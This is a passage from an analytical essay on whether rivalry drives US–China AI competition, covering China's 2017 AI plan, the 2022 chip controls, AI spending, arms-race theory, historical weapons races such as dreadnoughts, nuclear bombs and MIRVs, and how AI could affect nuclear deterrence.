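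The State Council gave a mixture of reasons in 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It called AI a new focus of international competition and described China's security situation as more complex. It also hoped AI would bring new economic growth, help with an ageing population and maintain social stability. Its main numerical targets were economic. It wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020, which Ding estimates was ten times the 2017 level, and 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

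The plan's translators disagreed about the main reasons for it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argues that Chinese officials were mainly thinking about problems at home, such as the cost of health care, and that military modernisation was one goal among several. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster attribute the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology and its allies, which were losing influence; the plan gave the ministry a new AI office. Elsa Kania puts more weight on international competition and on China's intention to pass civilian advances to its armed forces.

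We can't tell which came first from the text of China's AI plan because, as Creemers notes, the drafters included some phrases only to soothe other parts of the bureaucracy. China's treatment of other technologies is more informative. From the 1980s Beijing gave biotechnology a national policy, thirty key laboratories and about 1.5 billion yuan, and Ding sees the AI plan as following much the same model. China would therefore probably have had an AI plan even without an American rival, though the rivalry helps explain the plan's military content and AlphaGo helps explain its urgency.

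This sequence fits the feedback pattern better than either of the simple patterns. In the Richardson example, one state adds arms for purely domestic reasons and its rival responds anyway. Similarly, Chinese ministries wrote a plan largely to promote economic growth, and people in Washington treated it as the start of a race.

### Why did Washington restrict chips in 2022?

The US Commerce Department announced the chip controls, the most important American step against Chinese AI, on 7 October 2022. Most people had never used a modern chatbot at that point, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later.

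The official reasons for the controls were mostly military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, make faster military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, a senior Commerce Department official, also mentioned China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so the 2017 plan had become part of the American case.

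Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but because advanced chips were so fundamental, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Commerce officials cited this phrase when they briefed the public on the controls, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

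Sullivan thought chips were important because of what they made possible, and he wanted a large lead because the United States faced a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". But he considered three groups of technologies especially important: computing (which included AI), biotechnology and clean energy. Since he wanted to stay ahead in all three, he was probably not reacting mainly to AI.

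Sullivan had also learned from the war in Ukraine. He said that after the United States and its allies cut off technology exports to Russia, it had to put dishwasher chips into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent it from acquiring new weapons.

Protectionism is a poor explanation for the controls, because they reduced American chipmakers' sales. The Bureau's stated reason doesn't settle the question, since the law it acts under lets it restrict exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It would have cited security even if officials had mainly wanted to protect American industry.

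The controls are good evidence that rivalry shapes AI policy. Washington had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, over concerns that had little to do with AI, and it might well have tightened controls further without an AI boom. But AI helps explain which goods it restricted. In the months before October 2022, the Bureau had already restricted particular companies' sales of chips it considered essential for highly capable AI.

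### Who pays for AI?

The government and armed forces pay for only a small part of AI development in the United States. If rivalry were the main reason for this spending, they should be paying for much of it. The figures below cover different years and different kinds of spending, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About $650 billion in capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | About $53 billion over three years promised by Alibaba in 2025 |
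| State | $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research under a 2022 law | About $47 billion for a national chip fund (2024) and $8 billion for an AI fund (2025) |
| Armed forces | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 | More than $1.6 billion a year on AI, according to a 2021 CSET estimate |

Sullivan pointed out that the $52 billion chip programme was larger than the Manhattan Project, even after adjusting for inflation. The four American companies planned to spend about $52 billion a month in 2026, mostly on data centres. They expect to recover the money from customers, so CEPA regards revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in AI.

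Rivalry may still increase private spending through public contracts and lighter regulation, or because investors expect the government to rescue an important AI company that gets into trouble. But these effects can't explain most of a commercial boom.

The Chinese state has a larger role, especially in chips. Its chip funds predate the American controls, which came more than eight years after Beijing adopted a national semiconductor policy in June 2014. By early 2018 the first fund had raised over $20 billion, according to Ding. Chinese officials already regarded dependence on foreign technology as a security risk and an obstacle to making more valuable goods. The controls gave them a stronger reason to continue. Rivalry is therefore probably a more important reason for funding Chinese chips than for funding AI as a whole.

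### Is this an arms race?

In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Paul Scharre replied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, for two reasons. Military spending was growing more slowly than Michael Wallace's threshold for an arms race, 10 percent a year, and AI is a general technology with no unit to count, unlike the battleships that Britain and Germany competed to build.

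The spending argument looked weaker within a few years, as the Pentagon's requests for AI money grew by about 31 percent a year between 2021 and 2024. But Wallace's threshold applies to military spending as a whole, and Scharre later told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. At that share, 31 percent growth in AI spending adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the growth of the whole budget.

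More recent budgets are harder to reconcile with Scharre's view. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3 percent of a total defence request of roughly $1 trillion. For fiscal 2027 it requested about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, out of $1.5 trillion. The two figures for autonomy may not cover the same programmes, much of the money would buy aircraft and boats rather than AI, and Congress does not always provide what the Pentagon requests. Even so, autonomous weapons are no longer a negligible part of the budget, and the total request grew by about half in one year, far above Wallace's threshold.

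China's official military budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. The official figure leaves out some military spending, however. It is also unclear whether the two countries are mainly responding to each other. The American request included money for ships and missile defence, which the United States wants partly for reasons other than China. The United States may be starting a build-up of the size Wallace had in mind, but there is not yet good evidence of a two-sided build-up in AI.

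Scharre's point about counting still holds, though uncertainty about a rival's AI can also worsen a rivalry. He now describes an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that learn to use AI best will gain the most.

Scharre also warned in 2021 that believing in an arms race could lead countries to skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Pete Hegseth has since called military AI a race in which speed wins. In remarks quoted by Lawfare, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not reliably do what people want. The danger Scharre described can arise even if the build-up never meets Wallace's definition of an arms race.

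### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese officials mostly talk about AI as something to use throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027. Earlier that year Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

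Other Chinese behaviour fits poorly with a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their best models, so Americans can download and run them. In 2025 Beijing also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would presumably want all the good chips it could get.

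There is some evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Company leaders have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Beijing might also have unpublished plans. Refusing American chips could make sense for a government preparing for a longer race in which Washington might cut off supplies at any time.

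Spending supports the more cautious interpretation, but not decisively. Alibaba's promise comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Some of that gap is due to a shortage of chips in China, so it does not prove that China is less ambitious. Since Chinese models are only months behind, Beijing could join a race to superintelligence fairly quickly if it decided to.

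On the public evidence of late 2026, some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the government wants widespread use of AI, independence from American suppliers and a leading position in the world. There is no good evidence of a national crash programme to build superintelligence. American officials who think one exists are filling gaps in the evidence with what they already believe about China, much as Wendt would expect.

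### Has AI made the rivalry worse?

If AI has intensified the rivalry, hostility should have grown faster after AI became important. American public opinion is one measure of hostility that does not depend on AI programmes. In Pew Research Center polls, 47 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in 2018. By the spring of 2022, before the October chip controls and the release of ChatGPT, the share had reached 82 percent. It was 83 percent in 2023 and 77 percent in 2025. Most of the increase therefore came during the trade war and the pandemic. But public opinion is only a rough guide to what governments think, and officials were worrying about Chinese AI well before most voters were.

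The release of DeepSeek's R1 model provides a more direct test. In January 2025, a Chinese company with little publicly known state backing nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model, reportedly at a much lower cost. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. If AI drives rivalry, hostility should have risen after the release, even in areas unrelated to technology.

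American tariffs on China rose sharply over the next three months, but Trump had campaigned on tariffs and justified them by citing the trade deficit and fentanyl. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, but that same month it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China. DeepSeek probably encouraged talk of a race, but any wider effect on relations between the two countries is hard to find.

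The rivalry began too early for AI to have started it, but the dates cannot show how bad relations would be today without AI. By 2022 American hostility to China was already so high that it had little room to grow. Relations might also have recovered after the pandemic if AI had not given both governments a new reason for suspicion, so AI could have had an effect even if hostility stayed level.

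## What earlier weapons and technologies show

Earlier rivalries let us compare what happened when enemies acquired a new technology with what happened when friends did. They also show who pushed for the technology and whether it made relations worse.

### Competition and the spread of technology

The broadest evidence that international competition speeds up technological change comes from Milner and Solstad. They measured how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. Their data contain more than 80,000 yearly observations of how much of a technology a country had per person.

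They measured competition by how evenly power is spread among states, not by how hostile states are to each other. They judged power by each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. In their model, two states in a dispute both stand firm only if they are close in strength, because otherwise the weaker one backs down. Evenly matched pairs are more common when power is spread evenly, which gives leaders more reason to overrule the industries that a new technology would harm.

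The estimated effect is large. If the concentration of power falls by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary change over this period, the use of an average technology grows by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. Over ten years, use rises by nearly three quarters instead of about half. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, made the relationship about 20 percent stronger, as one would expect if governments were responding to threats.

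Sweden's first railways show how this could work. The Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding for more than 25 years, but it agreed to pay soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the war made defence more urgent.

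These findings support only part of the case that rivalry drives AI. Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of technology, and they found no link between the concentration of power and when the twenty technologies were invented. They also think their argument may apply less well to the most advanced technologies, such as chipmaking machines, because powerful states have reasons to keep these from others. There is also only one international system, and it has changed shape only a few times in two centuries, so something else that changed in the same decades could explain some of the effect.

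### Arms races and the wars that follow them

Other researchers have asked whether, conversely, military build-ups make conflict worse. Many early studies compared disputes between states in an arms race with disputes between states that were not. The political scientists Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl objected in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) that this comparison ignores whether the states were already rivals. Using data on pairs of states since the early nineteenth century, they found that arms races happen mostly between established rivals, and that the link between arms races and war is largely confined to those rivals.

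A state probably finds a build-up more threatening when it comes from an established rival. The two states already have unsettled disputes, memories of past crises and war plans against each other, so each can easily see the other's new weapons as preparation for an attack. Two states without a serious quarrel can modernise their forces in the same years and hardly notice each other's new weapons.

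An invented example shows why it matters whether researchers take rivalry into account. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states, of which 100 are rivals. The other 900 never race or fight. Half of the rival pairs race, and a fifth of those go to war, as do a fifth of the rival pairs that don't race. Of the 50 racing pairs, 10 fight, which is 20 percent. Of the 950 pairs that don't race, 10 also fight, which is about 1 percent. A researcher who ignored rivalry would conclude that arms races make war about 19 times as likely, although in this example they have no effect.

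Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes this error but creates two problems. First, the most hostile rivals may also arm fastest, so researchers could still mistake the effect of hostility for the effect of arms. Second, if an arms race helped turn two states into rivals, studying only established rivals will miss that effect. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether arms races lead to war directly, indirectly or not at all. Nobody has fully separated these possibilities, because governments arm when they expect trouble and no dataset records exactly how much trouble they expected.

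In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) judges individual arms races by whether the build-up was the state's best way to protect itself. If it was, arming was the right policy even if it provoked a war, and the race mostly reflected dangers that already existed. The race itself caused harm only when the build-up did not suit the state's situation, because it then made the state less safe and war more likely than it needed to be.

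Applying Glaser's distinction requires judging what would have happened if the state had not armed. It also differs from the distinction between technology and politics, because a state's situation includes the weapons its neighbours could build. A new invention might therefore leave two sensible governments with no better choice than to race. In that case, Glaser would not blame the race for what followed, but one could still blame the invention.

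### The dreadnought race

Britain and Germany were on poor terms well before HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, and their naval competition had also begun. In 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II infuriated the British public by congratulating the Boers of southern Africa on defeating a British-led raid. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 committing it to building a large battle fleet.

Admirals did much to drive the naval race between Britain and Germany. Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a German fleet strong enough to make Britain avoid a fight, and a popular Navy League, partly funded by the steelmaker Krupp, campaigned for it. In Britain, John Fisher championed the *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and had ten heavy guns where they usually had four. The design itself also affected the race, because it made older battleships obsolete, including the many that Britain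 owned, and so let Germany compete from a more equal start. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, and Britain ordered eight large warships in one year, though the extra German ships never appeared.

The naval race between Britain and Germany made relations worse and gave Britain another reason to side with France and Russia. It is less clear that the race caused the First World War. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made war "inevitable". History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* points out that the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong, because the Second World War followed the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. By 1912 Germany was moving money from its navy to its army, and the war of 1914 grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary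 and Serbia.

The United States and Japan were building dreadnoughts in the same years, but Britain did not treat either country as it treated Germany. Japan was an ally, and a British shipyard built it a battlecruiser, the *Kongō*. This suggests that whose ships looked threatening depended on politics. Geography mattered too, since the German fleet was based just across the North Sea.

By Glaser's standard, Germany's fleet looks like a mistake. It turned Britain against Germany without becoming strong enough to beat the Royal Navy, and it spent most of the First World War in port. Germany's decision to build the fleet probably did more to create the hostility than the invention of the dreadnought.

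### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The United States began work on the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany, before its arms race with the Soviet Union. Morgan (2000), in *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America*, traces that race to American fears in 1940 that Germany would get the bomb first. Refugee scientists did much to spread this fear. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, which removed the original reason for the American project, but the work continued. The United States was still at war with Japan and had spent about $2 billion on the project.

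Of the cases here, the atomic bomb comes closest to being a weapon that arrived before the rivalry. The Soviet Union was an American ally while the United States was building it. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, warned President Truman that American possession of the bomb would "almost certainly stimulate feverish activity" by the Soviets. Stalin greatly expanded the small Soviet bomb programme after the bombing of Hiroshima.

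But Washington and Moscow already distrusted each other. The United States had shared atomic research with Britain while trying to hide it from the Soviet Union, whose spies were stealing it. The two governments would probably have quarreled over Poland and the future of Germany even without the bomb. The bomb also strained American relations with Britain, but that alliance survived. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with the British in 1946, which they resented, and they tested their own bomb in 1952. The two countries resumed cooperation in 1958.

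The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that an expected weapon can raise fear. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American officials debated whether to build a far more powerful bomb. A committee of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it, partly because its destructive power might have no limit. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, whom Morgan quotes, the warning backfired because supporters of the bomb took that power as a reason to hurry, imagining the Soviet Union getting it first. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

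This closely resembles the mechanism that Hendrycks, Aschenbrenner and others expect with superintelligence, and it suggests that warnings about a technology's dangers can speed up a race. However, the officials who reacted this way already regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy, so the prospect of a hydrogen bomb made an existing rivalry more frightening.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several nuclear warheads and can aim each at a different place. American engineers developed the idea around 1962, about fifteen years into the Cold War, so the weapon did not start the rivalry. Researchers have studied in unusual detail why the United States built it.

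Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told senators in 1969 that the United States had begun work on MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each hit a different target, before it knew about the Soviet missile defences around Moscow. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, said planners in 1961 and 1962 had found that they had more targets than missiles. Their testimony, collected in Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV*, contradicts the common explanation that the United States developed MIRVs to overwhelm the Moscow defences. Ruchonnet's *MIRV* (1976), a formerly secret history written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, cites both the growing list of targets and the need to get past defences that Americans had expected since the late 1950s.

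The United States did not develop MIRVs to catch up with the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it had about ten times as many long-range bombers and missiles. Some of the pressure for MIRVs came from within Washington. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to limit the number of missiles and avoid building a costly missile defence system. MIRVs helped with both, since they put more warheads on the same missiles and showed that defences could be overwhelmed. Potter (1977) notes that supporters also defended MIRVs as a bargaining chip for talks with Moscow. With so many justifications, the programme could easily survive the loss of one, as it did in 1972, when a treaty limited missile defences but the United States kept its MIRVs.

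The physicist Herbert York, Livermore's first director, thought technology made MIRVs almost unavoidable, because so many lines of research were leading towards them that stopping any one would have made little difference. One of those lines came from space flight. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* describes vehicles that placed several satellites in different orbits as direct predecessors of the device that releases the warheads.

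Leitenberg replies that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons". The Soviet Union showed with its early Venus probes that it could release a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite, but it did not deploy multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on land-based missiles until 1975. This delay is good evidence against technological determinism, though the Soviet Union may also have lacked small enough warheads and accurate enough guidance in the early 1960s.

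Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), the best-known study of the decision, took a middle position. Greenwood found that five groups had invented MIRVs at about the same time, but denied that they were "the inevitable result of the inexorable march of new technology". He argued that technology, bureaucratic pressure and the choices of senior officials were all needed to explain the decision. Morgan criticises Greenwood for treating MIRVs as a separate event, and sees them instead as one of many results of scientists' drive to invent and plentiful Cold War money.

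The five inventions fit both accounts. They suggest that the idea was technically feasible, as York thought. But the inventors presumably all knew that the Pentagon would pay for a better way to attack the Soviet Union. Without the rivalry, the same engineers might have built only satellites.

MIRVs then made the rivalry worse. Ruchonnet concedes that they probably contributed to the arms race, because Soviet leaders could see many accurate warheads as preparation for a first strike. According to a South Asian Voices summary of a chapter by Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, the Soviet Union had to intensify its own programme to keep up. Kienenger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would follow. The gamble made it harder for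 them to sustain their policy of better relations with Moscow.

Lobbying does not seem to have forced Nixon to go ahead with MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) points out that he was willing to offend hawks by opening relations with China and giving up nationwide missile defence. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long also consider domestic politics and the military secondary, according to South Asian Voices. MIRVs are therefore the clearest example of a feedback loop among these cases. The rivalry was the main reason to build them, and they gave each side more to fear. In Glaser's terms, the American build-up was probably a mistake, since the United States was well ahead and ended up facing thousands more Soviet warheads.

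### When the competitor was an ally

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project, called the Fifth Generation, to build computers that could reason. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could come to dominate the computer industry. That same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Strategic Computing, on which it spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle.

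The United States had no military quarrel with Japan. Officials and researchers who supported the programme pointed to Japanese competition when they asked Congress for money, but the armed forces wanted the equipment for a possible war with the Soviet Union. American companies later used China in a similar way to argue for whatever policy they preferred.

The contest had little effect on relations with Japan. The decade's trade disputes were mainly about cars, memory chips and other goods that already existed. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without much commercial success, and DARPA moved its money to other kinds of computing.

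Japan's plan to lead the world in AI alarmed Americans in the early 1980s, as China's did in 2017, but only China's plan became part of a military rivalry. This supports Wendt's view that politics decides which technology looks threatening. The Japanese case is a fairly easy test of that view, however, because the AI of the 1980s could do very little, hardly anyone expected it to give one country a decisive advantage, and Japan depended on the United States for its defence. It shows that competition over AI is not enough to make two states enemies, but not that allies would stay as relaxed about superintelligence.

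### Where AI differs

In each military case, some hostility or distrust came before the weapon, and the weapon usually made it worse. That pattern may look more regular than it is, because historians write most about weapons that enemies raced to build. AI also differs from these weapons in ways that could change the result.

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argues that a technology's effects on world politics depend partly on how much the public sector drives innovation. Governments paid for dreadnoughts, nuclear bombs and MIRVs, so a government that no longer felt threatened could cancel its order. Companies pay for most AI, so an end to the rivalry would probably slow AI development less than the weapons cases suggest.

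A country can also give up battleships without harming its civilian economy, whereas giving up AI would mean losing medicines, software and much else. Railways are a better comparison because they too have civilian uses. But Sweden's government paid for railways only out of fear, after private investors had failed to build them, while private investors have been eager to pay for AI. Fear of a rival therefore probably matters less for whether a country adopts AI than for how its armed forces use it.

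Rivals can also catch up faster than they used to.

| Technology | First | Rival | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb (first test) | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb (first test) | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| MIRVs on land-based missiles | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |
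| AI reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because a model that does well on tests is not yet a weapon, and an army may need years to use it well. Even so, copying has become much easier. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet Union had to do its own research on accurate warheads even though the United States had already done it. Now anyone with enough chips can download a published AI model and run it the same day.

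When a technology is cheap to copy, states may have less reason to race for it, but diplomats also have less time to negotiate limits. MIRVs took about eight years to go from idea to deployed weapon, yet American and Soviet negotiators did not begin formal talks on limiting strategic weapons until November 1969, seven months before the first MIRVs entered service.

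## Do AI and nuclear competition feed each other?

Nuclear-armed states deter each other with second-strike forces. As the researcher Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, deterrence depends more on whether enough of a state's weapons would survive an attack than on how many warheads it has or how powerful they are. If AI made those weapons easier to find or stop, a state might build more of them, hide them better or prepare to fire them sooner. Larger forces and shorter warning times might then give governments new reasons to use AI, creating a feedback loop.

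### How AI could threaten a second strike

States protect their missiles by putting them in hardened silos, on mobile land launchers or on submarines. An attacker knows where the silos are, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. A mobile launcher is easy to destroy but very hard to track for long enough to hit. China and Russia rely partly on mobile launchers and the United States does not, so better tracking on land would mostly help the United States.

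AI may be making mobile missile launchers easier to find. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares using AI to track them to the phone apps that American car insurers offer. From location and speed data, an insurer can learn how a customer normally drives, notice a change after an hour at a pub, and tell when a teenager is driving. A military could similarly learn a missile unit's habits by combining satellite images, drone video and data from hacked phones. Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, developed the idea earlier in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). During the Cold War, satellites passed over a target only occasionally. Bracken doesn't expect any single sensor to solve the problem, but thinks AI could direct many sensors at once and identify the target from their data.

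Submarines are harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors in narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Some Chinese analysts think cheap underwater drones could monitor these passages and then follow a submarine, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. Others doubt that any country could deploy enough drones to cover the sea. China has more to fear from this than the United States does because it has six missile submarines to America's 14, and one Chinese expert considers China's worse than those of other nuclear powers.

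A cyberattack could also keep a state from retaliating by blocking the order to fire, even if all its missiles were intact. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology worry that AI could make such attacks so fast that leaders would have little time to detect them or work out who was responsible. In a crisis, that could push leaders to use their weapons while they still can.

Missile defences add to all these dangers, because an attacker with good defences only has to destroy enough of its enemy's missiles for those defences to intercept the rest.

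AI does not have to work perfectly to worry a government. In 2018, Chen and Zhu, two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers merely by making nuclear retaliation less credible. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports their view that American tracking technology was already worrying China and Russia.

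### How many launchers are enough?

A simple example shows how quickly such worries could enlarge an arsenal. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a state wants 20 missiles to reach their targets after an enemy has struck first, and each launcher has one missile. The number of launchers it needs is

20 ÷ (share that survives the attack × share that gets past the defences).

| Launchers the attacker destroys | Missiles the defences stop | Launchers needed | Launchers that survive |
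|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | 20 |
| Half | None | 40 | 20 |
| Nine-tenths | None | 200 | 20 |
| Nine-tenths | Half | 400 | 40 |

Improvements in tracking matter most when tracking is already good. With no missile defences, a state that needs 20 surviving launchers must add 20 if an attacker goes from destroying none of its launchers to destroying half. It must add 200 if the attacker goes from destroying 90 percent to destroying 95 percent.

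A state can also make its launchers harder to hit or fire them sooner. If decoys and frequent movement cut the losses from nine-tenths to eight-tenths, the state facing missile defences would need 200 launchers instead of 400. If it fired before the enemy's warheads arrived, it would lose no launchers and need only 40. This is by far the cheapest option, but leaders would have to decide within minutes, based on a warning that could be false.

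If an attacker can destroy only a fixed number of launchers, however many the state has, the example exaggerates how many more the state needs to build. If that limit is 180, the state needs 200 launchers without missile defences and 220 with them, because every launcher beyond the first 180 survives.

In practice the state would not know how good its enemy's tracking was. If it thought it might lose anywhere from half to nine-tenths of its launchers, it would need between 40 and 200, and a cautious government would build 200. The enemy would see five times as many launchers as the state might need for retaliation, and could reasonably question the purpose of the rest.

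### How nuclear forces create demand for AI

Shorter warning times are the clearest reason for a nuclear power to want AI. The Pentagon believes China is building sensors on the ground and in space that would let it launch on warning, meaning after it detects an attack but before the first warhead explodes. Chinese experts cited by China Brief fear that commanders couldn't absorb all the data in that time. They see AI as a way to separate real warnings from false ones. Some also imagine it suggesting how to respond.

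A rival's missiles can also create demand for AI to find them. Bracken wrote in 2020 that armed forces were hunting for mobile missiles because they wanted to be able to destroy missiles that could harm them and because they did not want to fall behind their rivals in using AI. The United States was mainly looking for missiles in North Korea, Iran and other smaller states. But software that can find a North Korean launcher might also find a Chinese one, so China could feel threatened by a programme that the United States had begun for another purpose.

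A state with a weaker second-strike force may take more risks with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to let machines speed up nuclear decisions, while states that fear losing their weapons in the first minutes of a war have more reason to do so. The danger is that people will trust a machine when it is wrong. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. That system did not use machine learning. An officer might be less willing to overrule a machine-learning system that is usually reliable. Developers would also have to train such a system largely on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from.

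But armed forces have good reasons to be careful. They want weapons that work, and leaders generally want to control whether a conflict escalates. AI might even calm a crisis. Chen and Zhu suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about a rival they distrusted, and that AI could help inspectors check whether states were keeping disarmament promises.

There is much less evidence that nuclear competition drives AI development than that AI could threaten nuclear forces. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) notes that governments now use AI in many nuclear command systems, but that experts assume it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and monitoring forces. That assumption is partly guesswork, because the United States and China reveal little about how they use AI in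 these systems (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025, *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*). American nuclear weapons laboratories use OpenAI's models, but OpenAI developed those models for a much larger market. Nuclear competition therefore probably does little to drive AI development outside military uses.

### What explains China's build-up?

China's arsenal is the best place to look for signs that AI is already causing states to build nuclear weapons. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. The Pentagon put the number in the low 200s in 2020, above 400 in 2022 and above 600 in 2024. It expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

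These figures are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can account for 600 warheads only by assuming that China has already made as many as 160 for its new missile silos. American forecasts have also been badly wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number it had still not reached 32 years later. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once predicted for 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile, though American officials have called China a future nuclear "peer".

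China has been quicker to build launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Many are silos in three new fields, where the Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles. China seems to store nearly all its warheads away from its missiles.

American weapons are one explanation. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese-language debates about nuclear strategy and found growing fear that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. They call the dilemma "entangled" because steps in the conventional competition also affect the nuclear one. For instance, a precise conventional missile that the United States bought for a war over Taiwan might also be able to destroy a Chinese nuclear launcher. Chinese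 strategists had also become more afraid that the United States would use a small number of nuclear weapons in a war, partly because it had developed some with lower explosive power. Fravel and colleagues found only limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy. In their view, China was trying to protect its ability to retaliate, partly with cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons that could disrupt American missile defences.

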